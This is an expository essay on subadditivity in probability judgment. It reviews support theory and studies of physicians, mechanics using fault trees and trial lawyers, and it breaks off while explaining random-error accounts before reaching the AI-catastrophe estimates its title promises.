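# Subadditivity in Experts' Probability Judgments, and What It Implies for Estimates of AI Catastrophe

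## What it means for the parts to add up to more than the whole

Subadditivity is people's tendency to give an event a lower probability than the total they give its parts when judging them separately. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported a standard example. Some participants estimated the chances that a death in the United States resulted from cancer (18%), from a heart attack (22%) and from any other natural cause (33%). These categories together cover all natural causes, and the estimates add up to 73%. Other participants put the chance that a death resulted from any natural cause at 58%.

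Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) found in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* that even specialists, in this case physicians, tended to discount possibilities that a question did not name. This tendency matters most when there is no record of past cases to count and people build an estimate from its parts instead, as AI researchers and forecasters often do when they estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe.

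The rule that the 73% breaks is additivity, one of the axioms of probability. Williams and Mandel (2007), in *Do Evaluation Frames Improve the Quality of Conditional Probability Judgment?*, give the usual statement of it: if several events exclude one another and cover all the possibilities in question, their probabilities must add up to the probability that any one of them occurs. In symbols, for parts A₁ to Aₙ:

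P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ)

The probabilities of the parts should add up to the probability of the whole only if the parts don't overlap and together cover every case. Suppose a flight can arrive late because of bad weather, a technical fault, or any other reason. If bad weather and a technical fault can both delay the same flight, the separate probabilities may add up to more than the probability of a late arrival even if each estimate is correct, because the sum counts the overlapping cases twice. To avoid this, each late flight has to be counted under only one cause, such as its main one. Without the "any other reason" category, the parts should add up to less than the whole.

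### Probability as a property of descriptions

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler explain subadditivity by proposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, which the theory calls hypotheses, rather than to the events themselves. "Death due to an accident" and "death due to a traffic accident, a drowning, an electrocution or any other accident" describe the same deaths, so they should get the same probability. Tversky and Koehler claim that this kind of rewording usually changes the probability people give.

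They suppose that each description A has a degree of support, s(A), a positive number for the strength of the evidence that the description brings to a person's mind. Someone who judges how likely A is compares it with some alternative B and reports A's share of the total support:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The theory becomes an account of subadditivity with one further assumption, about what happens when a person replaces a general description with a list of specific possibilities, a step known as unpacking. If A is the general description and A₁ and A₂ are two exclusive parts that make it up, then:

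s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Under the left-hand inequality, a general description has no more support than an explicit list of what it covers. Under the right-hand inequality, that list, judged as a single item, has no more support than the total for its members judged one at a time. Tversky and Koehler originally treated the right-hand relation as an equality. Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky relaxed it in 1997, after they found that people gave an explicit "A₁ or A₂" a lower probability than the total they gave A₁ and A₂ separately.

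*Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai, uses one of Rottenstreich and Tversky's experiments to describe two ways that, in the theory, spelling something out can add support. One group read about a criminal trial and judged the probability that it would not end in a guilty verdict. Another group judged the probability that it would end in either a not-guilty verdict or a hung jury (a jury that cannot agree), rather than a guilty verdict. The second group's median estimate was higher, although the two wordings cover the same outcomes. The longer wording may have reminded people of hung juries. But even people who had already thought of a hung jury may give it more weight when they see it in print.

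### A worked example

The numbers below are invented, but they satisfy the inequalities. The example is a person considering whether a flight will be late. Each row shows the support for one description, the support for its alternative, and the probability the formula gives.

| Description judged | Its support | Support for the alternative | Judged probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late, rather than on time | 40 | 60 | 40% |
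| Late because of weather, a technical fault or any other cause, rather than on time | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Late mainly because of weather, rather than anything else | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Late mainly because of a technical fault, rather than anything else | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Late mainly for any other cause, rather than anything else | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| On time, rather than late | 60 | 40 | 60% |

The support for "late" is 40. Unpacking the causes within a single question raises it to 60, and the three causes judged separately have supports of 30, 20 and 25, which add up to 75. The flight is the same in every row and only the wording changes, yet the judged probability of a late arrival rises from 40% to 50% when the causes are unpacked, and the separate probabilities of the three causes add up to 75%.

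The same table shows why Tversky and Koehler expected different behaviour from two outcomes than from three or more. With two, "late" at 40% and "on time" at 60% make exactly 100%. This does not depend on the values chosen. Whatever s(A) and s(B) may be, the two judgments have the same denominator:

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)) + s(B) / (s(A) + s(B)) = 1

Psychologists call this binary complementarity. When the late arrivals are divided into three causes, though, the four possibilities receive 30%, 20%, 25% and 60%, or 135% in all. The total exceeds 100% because someone judging the weather delay compares it with "anything else", a packed description that covers technical faults, other causes and a punctual arrival without naming any of them. If "anything else" had the full support of its members, 20 + 25 + 60 = 105, the weather delay would get 30/135, or about 22%. The same calculation gives the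 other three possibilities about 15%, 19% and 44%, and all four add up to 100%. But the packed description has a support of only 70 in the table, so the weather delay gets 30/(30 + 70), or 30%. The same shortfall occurs when each of the other possibilities is judged. Every judgment is therefore at least as large as its proper share, and the total is never below 100%.

Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, derive the effect from the fact that unpacking a hypothesis raises its judged probability while unpacking its alternative lowers it. The size of the excess varies. According to *Support Theory*, it is larger when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies ("how many flights in a hundred?"), and it grows when the evidence is compatible with the hypotheses. Suppose a detective investigating a burglary has four suspects, all of whom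 had a key, and learns that the burglar had one too. The clue doesn't help tell the suspects apart, but it makes each one look more like the burglar when the detective considers that suspect alone. The packed alternative, "one of the others", gains less support, so all four probabilities can rise together.

### Where the inequalities fail

Binary complementarity, the rule that the probabilities of an event and its complement add up to 100%, holds only roughly. Williams and Mandel asked 40 undergraduates to imagine investigating an outbreak of illness. Before each of 28 judgments, the students saw 20 patient records showing whether a virus and the illness were present. They then judged how likely the illness was to occur, or not to occur, given the presence or absence of the virus. When the question named both outcomes ("present rather than absent"), as it did for half the students, the probabilities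 of illness and no illness added up to 95.9% on average. When it named only one, as it did for the other half, they added up to 89.1%. Psychologists call sums below 100% superadditivity, and they are the reverse of the usual pattern. Laura Macchi, Daniel Osherson and David Krantz had also found such sums in 1999, when they asked some people how probable it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline, and others how probable the reverse was. No choice of support values can reproduce these results, because under support theory two complementary judgments must add up to 100%. In Williams and Mandel's Toronto experiment, at least, the departure was small when the question named both outcomes, which is the form of judgment support theory describes.

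The left-hand inequality has held up less well. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues varied which examples they listed. Listing typical examples didn't change the judged probability, but listing atypical ones lowered it. People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". Sloman and colleagues propose that people read descriptions narrowly. People asked about "a disease" think of the common fatal ones, and a list that opens with less common ones distracts them from those. An unpacked list may therefore lead people to consider fewer possibilities, or weaker ones, than the general description would. Rottenstreich had developed the general form of the theory with Tversky, and he and his colleagues say that the theory as it stands cannot account for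 this result.

How similar the listed examples are to one another also affects the judgment. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked people for the probability that an Italian businessman would travel in the next month to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city", or to "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city". They matched the cities in pairs for typicality and support. Over four experiments with 1,115 participants, lists of dissimilar examples drew higher probabilities overall than lists of similar ones. In the first experiment, a small pilot, the description with no examples fell between the two. We therefore cannot assume that unpacking an event will raise its judged probability. Whether it does depends on what the list brings to mind that the general description did not.

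These failures concern wording within a single question. They do not undermine the section's opening finding that probabilities for separate parts tend to add up to more than the probability of the whole. Support theory has rivals in explaining that finding, and some of them attribute it to random error in judgment instead of discounted possibilities.

### Three ways of looking for it

Much of the evidence on subadditivity comes from experiments in which different groups judge the parts and the whole. One group estimates deaths from cancer, another deaths from heart attacks, and another deaths from natural causes in general. Participants never see the other questions, so they can't adjust their answers to be consistent, and researchers can attribute differences between groups to the wording. No participant gives contradictory answers, but the group averages can still show that some individuals'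 beliefs are inconsistent. If researchers assign people to groups at random and everyone's beliefs obey the additivity rule, the group means must obey it too, apart from sampling error. If the means for the parts add up to more than the mean for the whole, by more than sampling error can explain, then some people's beliefs must violate the rule.

Researchers often report medians, but a group's medians can look subadditive even when each person's estimates are consistent. Suppose three people estimate the probability of an event that divides into two exclusive parts. The first gives the parts 20% and 0%, the second 20% and 20%, and the third 0% and 20%, so their estimates for the whole are 20%, 40% and 20%. The median for each part is 20%, so the medians for the parts add up to 40%, but the median for the whole is 20%.

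Another design compares a short list with a longer one. Suppose one group divides 100% between a delay caused by weather, a delay for any other reason, and an on-time arrival, and gives them 20%, 15% and 65%. A second group's list also includes technical faults and crew shortages, and it answers 15% for weather, 12% for technical faults, 8% for crew shortages, 10% for any other reason and 55% for an on-time arrival. Both sets add up to 100%, so neither group has broken the additivity rule. But "any other reason" on the short list covers the same delays as technical faults, crew shortages and "any other reason" on the long one, and it received 15% where they received 30%. This isolates the part of the effect that comes from the residual, or leftover, category. The design cannot show that the longer list gives better estimates. People may learn something from it and be right to change their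 minds, or they may take an item's presence on the list as a hint that it is common. As the experiments on typical and atypical examples suggest, the result also depends on which items the researcher chose to add.

The most direct test is to have one person judge every part and the whole. If the figures conflict, that person's stated beliefs are inconsistent, and the researcher needs neither group averages nor assumptions about who resembles whom. The drawback is that participants can notice the conflict. Someone who has just given 30%, 20% and 25% for three causes of delay can add them and see that 40% for a delay of any kind is too low. Williams and Mandel cite earlier work by Mandel in which people's judgments of an event and its opposite came closer to 100% when the two questions were close enough together to make the connection obvious. They conclude that people make such errors because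 they fail to apply the rule, not because they fail to understand it. In their own experiment, each student judged both the illness and its absence, but in random order among 28 questions and after separate sets of records, and the sums still missed 100%. Seeing the related figures together therefore protects people from these errors, but merely having produced them all does not guarantee consistency. So an experiment with everything on one page will probably understate the errors people make when they meet the questions weeks apart, or only ever meet one of them.

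### Which number is wrong

All three designs test whether judgments agree with one another, not whether they are true. If a person gives the late flight 40% and its three causes 75% in total, at least one of the figures is wrong. The true probability could be 40%, 75%, something in between, or outside that range. We can conclude only that the sizes of the two errors add up to at least 35 points, not how much of the error is in each figure.

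Tversky and Koehler's theory does not settle the question either. On one reading, the general description leaves out real possibilities, which suggests that the whole is too low. On another, equally possible reading, each part gains from being judged alone against a vague "anything else", which suggests that the parts are too high. Both can happen at once, as in the invented table, where evenly weighted support would put the three causes at about 56% together, between the 40% and the 75%. Even the 56% is only a consistent figure and may not be accurate.

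To learn which judgment is inaccurate, a researcher needs a standard outside the judgments. Williams and Mandel had one because the patient records determined the correct answer to every question. They found that students overestimated outcomes with a true probability of zero and underestimated those above 40%, by more as the true probability approached 100%. For causes of death, mortality statistics provide a standard. Where none exists, a forecaster who notices the mismatch can restore additivity equally well by scaling the three causes down to 16%, 11% and 13% or by raising the whole to 75%.

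## Possibilities left unnamed: studies of physicians

Doctors routinely estimate probabilities. When a patient arrives with chest pain, a doctor must judge how likely a heart attack is, how likely a clot-dissolving drug is to cause serious bleeding, and what would happen without the drug. Tests and published research can reduce the uncertainty, but often not quickly enough, and treatment then depends on the doctor's own judgment. Doctors also know far more about the possibilities they judge than the undergraduates in many psychology experiments know about theirs, so studying them helps test whether expertise prevents subadditivity. Redelmeier and colleagues ran four experiments on medical judgment, two with qualified doctors and two with fourth-year medical students.

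### Abdominal pain and "none of the above"

In one experiment, 59 house officers (doctors still in hospital training) at Stanford University read about a 22-year-old Hollywood actress who came to the emergency department after 12 hours of pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Her last normal period had been four weeks earlier. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, estimated probabilities for gastroenteritis (inflammation of the stomach and gut), ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy outside the womb) and "none of the above". The other half were given the same list plus three more diagnoses: appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease (an infection of the reproductive organs). The researchers told all the doctors that the patient had only one condition, so their figures should add up to 100%.

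"None of the above" on the short list covers the same diagnoses as the last four items on the long list, but the doctors gave it 50% on average and gave those four items a total of 69%. The extra 19 points came mostly from gastroenteritis, which fell from 31% to 16%. Since the figures had to add up to 100%, ectopic pregnancy must have fallen from about 19% to about 15%. The doctors therefore judged gastroenteritis much more likely than ectopic pregnancy, which can kill an untreated patient, when they were given the short list, but about equally likely when they were given the long one.

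Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the effect to memory and attention. As with the hung jury, the longer list may have reminded people of something they had overlooked, or led them to give more weight to something they had already considered. The actress's case doesn't show how much each contributed. A junior doctor might well forget pelvic inflammatory disease, but appendicitis is hard to forget because pain in the lower right of the abdomen is its textbook sign. Many of the doctors with the short list had presumably thought of appendicitis, but may still have given too little weight to the category that contained it.

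Experts should forget fewer possibilities in their field, so expertise ought to reduce the memory effect. It is less clear why expertise would help with a possibility they know about but the question doesn't mention.

### A heart attack and its four outcomes

The researchers' experiment with 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University left little room for forgetting. The patient was a 67-year-old retired farmer with a heart attack. He had no fluid on his lungs, his blood pressure had not dropped, his heart rhythm was normal and his medical history was unremarkable. The hospital admitted him and treated him in the usual way. Each doctor judged the probability of just one outcome, which the researchers assigned at random:

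| Outcome | Average judged probability |
| --- | --- |
| Dying during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Surviving the stay but dying within a year | 26% |
| Living for more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Surviving for more than ten years | 69% |

The patient can have only one of these outcomes, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but the averages add up to 164%. With about 13 doctors per outcome, the 95% confidence interval for the total is wide, from 134% to 194%, but even its lower end is well above 100%. The last two outcomes alone add up to 124%.

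Doctors already know that a cardiac patient might live another five years, or another fifteen. Redelmeier and colleagues therefore attribute the excess over 100% to attention, since each question named one stretch of time and left the rest unspecified. Random error in the estimates could also push such a total above 100%.

All four average estimates in the experiment were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature, which is some evidence that at least part of the error was in the separate estimates. The comparison is rough, because published frequencies describe groups of patients and this man had few signs of complications. His good condition might justify a high estimate for surviving more than ten years, but it is less likely to justify an unusually high estimate for dying in hospital.

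### Survival against death

The 164% could also arise if people overestimate any outcome they are asked about. In that case, their estimates should add up to more than 100% even when there are only two outcomes. Redelmeier and colleagues gave the farmer's case to 149 fourth-year medical students at the University of Toronto. Half judged the probability that he would survive his hospital stay, and the other half judged the probability that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, with a confidence interval of 94% to 104%.

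This is what support theory predicts for an event and its opposite. A student who considers whether the patient will survive can hardly avoid considering whether he will die, so neither outcome is judged less likely for being left out of the question. The researchers conclude that people overestimate the possibility a question specifies relative to those it leaves unspecified, and that being the subject of the question is not enough to cause this.

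"Surviving the hospital stay" is also a packed description of three of the outcomes that the Tel Aviv doctors judged. The students gave it 78%, while the doctors' figures for the three outcomes add up to 150%. The two groups had different training, so the comparison is loose, but their estimates of the chance of death in hospital were fairly close, at 14% for the doctors and 21% for the students. That difference is too small to explain a gap of 72 points. Still, it would have been better to ask the doctors the survival question as well, because Redelmeier and colleagues interpret the doctors' total using evidence from students that people judge two opposite outcomes consistently.

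### Is the question a hint?

The doctors may instead have assumed that nobody would ask about an outcome unless it was reasonably likely, and raised their estimates accordingly. Treating a question as information in this way is often sensible.

Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this may contribute to the effect, but give three reasons to think it is not the whole explanation. If mentioning an outcome in a question made that outcome seem more likely, the students' estimates of survival and death should have added up to more than 100%, but they did not. The Tel Aviv doctors also knew other physicians were evaluating different outcomes, and the effect was still large. Finally, the effect had appeared in non-medical experiments in which participants knew the researchers had chosen the outcome at random.

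The evidence from random selection is the strongest of these, because an outcome picked at random carries no hint about how likely it is, though the participants were not judging medical cases. The argument from survival and death is less convincing. Asking whether a patient will survive suggests that he might die, so a hint might not raise the estimate for survival at all. Telling doctors that colleagues had other outcomes to judge weakens the hint without removing it, because the doctors could still assume that the researchers had considered each outcome worth asking about.

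The objection has more force against the fourth experiment, in which Redelmeier and colleagues looked at a treatment decision instead of a probability. They had 148 fourth-year students at Toronto read about a 43-year-old journalist with two days of fever and headache. She had had lupus, an autoimmune disease, for 15 years and took a daily steroid for it. She didn't look sick and her neck wasn't stiff, but she was tender over the sinuses. Half the students then read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other half read a sentence that also named inflammation of the brain's blood vessels, lupus affecting the brain, an opportunistic infection inside the skull and a subdural haematoma, which is bleeding between the brain and the skull. The researchers asked all the students whether they would order a CAT scan of the head.

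Of the students who read the short sentence, 20% recommended a scan, compared with 32% of those who read the long one. The researchers had predicted this because sinusitis doesn't normally call for a scan, and it gets more weight when it is the only diagnosis named. If the two groups were equal in size, the difference comes to about nine students. The wording affected what the students would do for the patient, not only a number on a questionnaire. But a student could reasonably infer from a sentence naming four serious conditions inside the skull that the writer was worried about them. None of the three replies rules this out, because the students were not judging complementary outcomes and the researchers did not present the diagnoses as a random selection.

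### One doctor, every diagnosis

The Tel Aviv doctors each judged the probability of one outcome. In *Probabilistic reasoning and clinical decision-making* (2003), Cahan and colleagues gave 84 residents and trained physicians in family medicine, internal medicine and cardiology a description of a patient with chest pain. Each doctor estimated the probability of every condition in the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms.

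About 55 of the doctors (65%) gave estimates that added up to more than 100%. The average total was 137%, and individual totals ranged from 44% to 290%.

A total above 100% can be consistent if a patient can have more than one condition, such as heart disease and acid reflux. The total is then the number of conditions the doctor expects the patient to have. A total of 137% would mean 1.37 of the listed conditions on average, which isn't absurd, but 290% would mean almost three at once. Overlap could therefore explain some of the moderate totals, but it is a poor explanation for the highest ones. If the doctors were judging which single condition had caused the pain, overlap explains none of the totals above 100%. A total below 100%, such as the 44%, could be consistent if the doctor thought the cause was probably something not on the list.

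Cahan and colleagues were interested in the totals because of the threshold approach, in which a doctor decides whether to test or treat by comparing the probability of a disease with a cut-off. Suppose a doctor treats a condition when its probability is above 30%, and gives it 37% in a set of estimates that add up to 137%. If the doctor scales all the estimates down proportionally to total 100%, the 37% becomes 27% and treatment is no longer justified, even though the patient's condition is the same.

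The doctors also disagreed with one another. The standard deviation of their estimates was between 16 and 21 percentage points for each diagnosis. Cahan, Gilon and colleagues (2005) followed this up in *Clinical experience did not reduce the variance in physicians' estimates* by asking doctors of different specialties at four teaching hospitals in Jerusalem to estimate probabilities for three patients with chest pain. Experienced doctors agreed with one another no better than less experienced ones. This doesn't show whether experience makes a doctor's totals more consistent, since doctors can disagree widely while each gives figures that add up to 100%. But if practice regularly corrected doctors' estimates, we would expect experienced doctors to agree more than less experienced ones.

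### Estimates of a single disease

There seem to be few close replications of the 1995 and 2003 studies, and apparently none from 2025 or 2026. Some later researchers have instead compared doctors' estimates for individual diseases with the actual rates. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 553 primary care practitioners and found that the practitioners overestimated the probability of common diagnoses both before and after a test.

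The errors can be very large. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (2024) is a survey of 414 doctors in Istanbul with an average of about 17 years in practice. Before any test result, their median estimate of the probability that the patient they read about had breast cancer was 10%, while the researchers' evidence-based figure was 0.2%. The median estimates for cervical and colorectal cancer were both 5%, against 0.01% and 0.06% respectively.

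Doctors who discount unnamed alternatives would overestimate the probability of breast cancer, since a question about it leaves out every other explanation, including that nothing is wrong. But doctors might also overestimate it because missing a cancer does so much harm, or because they find it hard to express very small probabilities as percentages. The researchers measured accuracy and didn't test whether the estimates for different diseases added up.

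A more recent study of medical reasoning, *Medical student syndrome* (2026), also concerns accuracy. Its title refers to medical students' tendency to suspect that they have the diseases they are studying. In its survey, 48% of those who answered a question comparing a stroke with a migraine got it right. The figure was 33% for a question comparing a rare adrenal tumour with panic disorder. The wrong answers are mistakes in Bayesian reasoning, which combines how common a disease is with how well it fits the symptoms. They show that medical knowledge doesn't guarantee good probability judgment, but they are not evidence of subadditivity.

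Doctors make a different error when an outcome depends on several steps. If a procedure has a 60% chance of working, and the patient then has an independent 50% chance of recovering, the chance of both is 30%. The chance of both can never be higher than the chance of either one. Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022), in *Analysis of Physicians’ Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, asked 215 physicians about outcomes that required two independent events, and 78.1% of them gave the outcome a higher probability than they gave at least one of the events. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. It is the opposite of the error in the Tel Aviv experiment, where the probabilities of the parts were too high for the whole.

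### Does naming the alternatives help?

Redelmeier and colleagues know of no simple way to eliminate the effect, but they recommend that doctors break up broad categories and compare possibilities at a similar level of detail, instead of setting one specific diagnosis against an unspecified group of others. They also think that listing the alternatives to a favoured diagnosis could reduce overconfidence in it. Their experiment with the actress supports this to some extent, because the probability assigned to gastroenteritis halved when the list included more alternatives. They did not test whether the advice makes doctors more accurate.

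In her 1996 master's thesis, *The Effects of Manipulating the Degree of Belief in a Diagnostic Hypothesis*, LeBlanc found a case where naming alternatives had no such effect. She showed 58 medical students at McMaster University photographs of 16 patients. One group read a short case history with one suggested diagnosis and rated its likelihood from 1 to 7. She gave another group the same diagnosis along with four alternatives and asked them to add any others that came to mind. Support theory predicts that the second group would rate the original diagnosis lower, but their average rating was slightly higher, at 5.56 compared with 5.26.

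The rise is weak evidence. It was significant in one statistical test, but a broader analysis that included a third group, whose members wrote their own diagnoses, showed no reliable difference between the groups. The absence of the expected fall matters more. LeBlanc suggests that the photographs let students rule out the alternatives, which made the original diagnosis look even better. The diagnoses that Redelmeier and colleagues added to the actress's list, by contrast, were all believable causes of her pain.

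LeBlanc tested this explanation with 52 psychology undergraduates and general knowledge questions. Students gave a probability to one suggested answer, which was listed either with only "something else" or with further answers as well. When the further answers were plausible, the probability of the original answer fell by 17 percentage points on average. When they were unrelated to the question, it fell by only 5. LeBlanc also had the students answer some of the short questions again in the longer form, and there unrelated alternatives raised the probability of the original answer by about 5 points. Listing alternatives can therefore make someone more confident in an answer they favour if the alternatives are implausible enough. This is close to what Sloman and colleagues found when they listed uncommon diseases, although they measured the probability of the category that the list described.

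LeBlanc's medical experiment also provides some direct evidence about attention. An expert in internal medicine had identified which signs of each disease were visible in the photographs. Students who had one diagnosis in mind listed 59% of these signs, while students told to avoid reaching a diagnosis listed 44%. The first group was hardly more likely to report signs that were absent from the photograph, so naming a disease seems to have helped them notice evidence that was really there. That is useful when the named disease is the right one, but a doctor who considers only one diagnosis may collect the evidence for it more thoroughly than the evidence for its rivals, before estimating any probabilities.

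## Cutting and extending a list: mechanics, managers and trial lawyers

Engineers often draw a fault tree to work out how a system could fail. The tree begins with the failure, such as a car that won't start, and branches into the general kinds of fault that could cause it. Each kind is then divided into more specific faults. For example, "defective fuel system" might divide into an empty tank, a blocked fuel line and a broken pump. Because no one can think of every fault, a tree usually has a residual branch labelled "all other problems".

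A researcher can test the person who uses the tree by removing some of the named branches. As with the short list of diagnoses for the actress, the residual should then grow to cover what is missing:

residual on the short tree = residual on the full tree + total for the removed branches

The test is older than support theory, and it comes from a study of cars.

### Why a car won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) set the test in *Fault Trees*, using trees with four to eight branches for the event "a car fails to start". Some college students saw a full tree with seven branches and divided 100 starting failures among them. Others saw a tree without three of the branches and did the same. These were their average answers, rounded to whole numbers:

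| Branch | Full tree | Tree without starting system, ignition and vandalism | Tree without battery, fuel and other engine problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insufficient battery charge | 26 | 43 | removed |
| Defective starting system | 20 | removed | 36 |
| Defective fuel system | 19 | 31 | removed |
| Defective ignition system | 14 | removed | 34 |
| Other engine problems | 8 | 12 | removed |
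| Mischievous acts or vandalism | 5 | removed | 7 |
| All other problems | 8 | 14 | 23 |
| What "all other problems" should have received | 8 | 47 | 61 |

When the tree omitted the starting, ignition and vandalism branches, the probability assigned to "all other problems" should have risen from 8 to 47 percent, but it rose only to 14. That increase was about a sixth of the missing branches' probability. On the other short tree, the share was a little over a quarter. The rest went to the branches still listed.

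Forgetting is a poor explanation for some of this. Nearly every driver knows that batteries go flat, and students who saw the full tree attributed 26 failures in 100 to the battery. Students whose tree had no battery branch attributed only 23 in 100 to "all other problems", even though that category now included flat batteries, fuel faults, other engine faults and everything else.

Fischhoff and colleagues also gave the task to experienced mechanics, whose residual grew by only about half as much as it should have. The mechanics did better than the students, who failed to move 70% to 85% of the missing probability into the residual, but their error was still large for people who repair these faults for a living.

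Adding detail to the tree, throughout or under some of its branches, had little effect on the estimates. Splitting one branch into two, however, increased the share that people gave to the same faults. The estimates seem to depend less on how fully the tree describes a fault than on whether people estimate that fault separately.

The shortfall is now called pruning bias. Laurette Dubé-Rioux and J. Edward Russo found it among hospitality managers in 1988, so it is not limited to cars or mechanics.

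### Why the leftover category stays small

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The availability explanation is that people judge a category by what comes to mind, and "all other problems" brings little to mind. The ambiguity explanation is that some faults fit more than one branch. If a loose cable stops the battery from powering the starter, the fault could go under the battery or the starting system, so someone whose tree has no battery branch can reasonably put it under the starting system. The credibility explanation is that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes, and so assume that little is left over.

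Ambiguity affects how we read the students' figures, because the calculation of what the residual "should" have received assumes that no fault can move to another named branch. The table gives some sign that faults did move. Without the battery branch, ignition rose from 14 to 34, while vandalism rose only from 5 to 7. Batteries and ignition are both electrical, so some students may have counted flat batteries as ignition faults. But on the tree that kept the battery and lost the starting and ignition systems, the battery's share grew by about the same proportion as the fuel system's, even though the fuel system has much less in common with the missing branches. Ambiguity can therefore explain at most part of the shortfall.

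To separate the explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the cover story and, separately, observed people coming up with causes of the fault. Chezy Ofir looked more closely at this search for causes in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), which reports four experiments on how people with more and less knowledge of a subject fill in a pruned tree.

Ofir found that people who came up with fewer reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a higher share than people who came up with more. If people judged this residual by counting the causes they could think of, those who thought of more causes would have given it the higher share. Producing a long list is hard, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that there couldn't be many other problems.

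In Ofir's last two experiments, people who knew little about the subject relied on how easily reasons came to mind, while people who knew more relied on the reasons themselves. The standard advice to stop and think about what a list leaves out may therefore mislead novices. A mechanic can treat each omitted fault that comes to mind as evidence that the residual is too small, but a novice who struggles to name a fifth fault may conclude that four were enough.

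### How a lawsuit will end

Pruning a tree removes possibilities from a list, but lawyers more often add them, because preparing a case involves spelling out how it might be won or lost. In *Forecasting Trial Outcomes*, Fox and Birke (2002) reported six studies with experienced attorneys on tort, child custody and antitrust cases.

Three of the studies tested whether the lawyers' probabilities added up to 100%. In one, the lawyers forecast the outcome of *Jones v. Clinton*, the sexual harassment suit that Paula Jones brought against President Bill Clinton. A lawsuit can end in a verdict or in some other way, such as a settlement, a dismissal by the judge or the plaintiff dropping the claim. *Forecasting Trial Outcomes* reports totals near 100% for two complementary outcomes and above 100% for longer lists of exclusive ones, as support theory predicts. Two more studies found that lawyers gave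 an outcome a higher probability when a single question listed specific ways it could happen.

Settlement is as routine for these lawyers as appendicitis is for a doctor in an emergency department, so they can hardly have forgotten the possibility. The effect looks more like a failure to give weight to something they knew.

In the sixth study, Fox and Birke asked the lawyers what they would advise a client to do about a settlement offer. The lawyers leaned towards refusing the offer when the description set out the ways the client might win, and towards accepting it when it set out the ways the client might lose. An invented example shows why the wording could matter. Suppose a plaintiff will receive $1 million if she wins and nothing if she loses, and the defendant offers $450,000. If her lawyer thinks she has a 40% chance of winning, a trial is worth $400,000 on average and she should take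 the offer. If a detailed description of the ways she could win raises the estimate to 50%, a trial is worth $500,000 on average and she should refuse it.

The study measured recommendations on written cases, and real clients also care about legal costs, delay and risk. Still, a lawyer's ordinary work may produce the same imbalance. A lawyer who has spent months developing three ways to win has unpacked their own side of the case far more than the other, and the opposing lawyer has done the same. Each may then overestimate their own chances, and the case may go to trial when a settlement would have left both clients better off.

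### What knowledge changes

These studies of lawyers, like the study of doctors in Tel Aviv, had no lay comparison group, so they show that experienced professionals are subadditive but not whether they are less so than other people. The study of mechanics and Ofir's study both allow that comparison, and their results agree. In Ofir's first experiment, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than those who knew less, but they still assigned too little probability to the residual.

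In the estimates about cars, mechanics failed to transfer about half of the missing probability, compared with 70% to 85% for students, so experience removed roughly a third of the error. The comparison is loose because the students' result varied a good deal depending on which branches Fischhoff and colleagues removed.

One possible explanation is that knowledge improves recall but not attention. Mechanics remember more of the missing faults, which closes part of the gap. The rest comes from faults they know about but don't weigh because the list omits them. Ofir's finding that knowledgeable people use the evidence they recall fits the first half of this explanation, and the lawyers' judgments fit the second.

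Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to the tree made little difference to people's estimates. This is evidence against the idea that the mechanics' error also came from forgetting specific faults. The full tree lists many such faults under each branch, and a mechanic who remembers that starters fail may not recall every way they do. But if reminders of specific faults mattered much, more detailed trees should have changed the estimates substantially.

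Experts might also do better than novices because they trust the diagram less. A student has little reason to doubt a professional-looking diagram, whereas a mechanic can see that it omits common faults. This could produce the gap even if mechanics and students recalled the same faults. It is a weaker explanation of why the mechanics still failed to transfer half of the missing probability, because an experienced mechanic should not need a diagram to know how often cars fail to start for the missing reasons.

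## Biased weighing, random error or reasonable inference

The mechanics knew why cars fail to start, and the lawyers knew that cases settle, yet both groups favoured the possibilities named in the question. Support theory attributes this to biased weighing, in which people give a possibility less weight when it is not named but included in a remainder such as "all other causes". Alternatively, people may weigh the evidence fairly but make random errors, or they may reasonably treat the wording of a question as a clue to its answer. Each explanation implies something different about how much expertise should help.

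Random error could cause subadditivity, even though errors that fall equally often in both directions might be expected to cancel out in an average. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, explain why they don't cancel when people judge probabilities. The idea is older than their paper. In 2007, for example, Bearden, Wallsten and Fox contrasted a "stochastic" account of subadditivity, based on random variation, with support theory. Costello and Watts's version is simple enough to test with arithmetic.

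### Misremembered cases

Suppose someone estimates how often flights are late by recalling past flights and counting the late ones. Each time they recall a flight, there is a chance d that they misremember a late flight as punctual or a punctual one as late. If 10 of 100 recalled flights were late and d is 0.1, they will on average count nine of the ten late flights as late, along with nine of the 90 punctual ones. Their average estimate is therefore 18% rather than 10%. The estimate is too high because every flight is equally likely to be misremembered and there are nine times as many punctual flights as late ones.

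If p is the true share of late flights in memory, then:

average estimate = (1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d

This pulls every estimate towards 50%, and no average estimate can be lower than d or higher than 1 − d.

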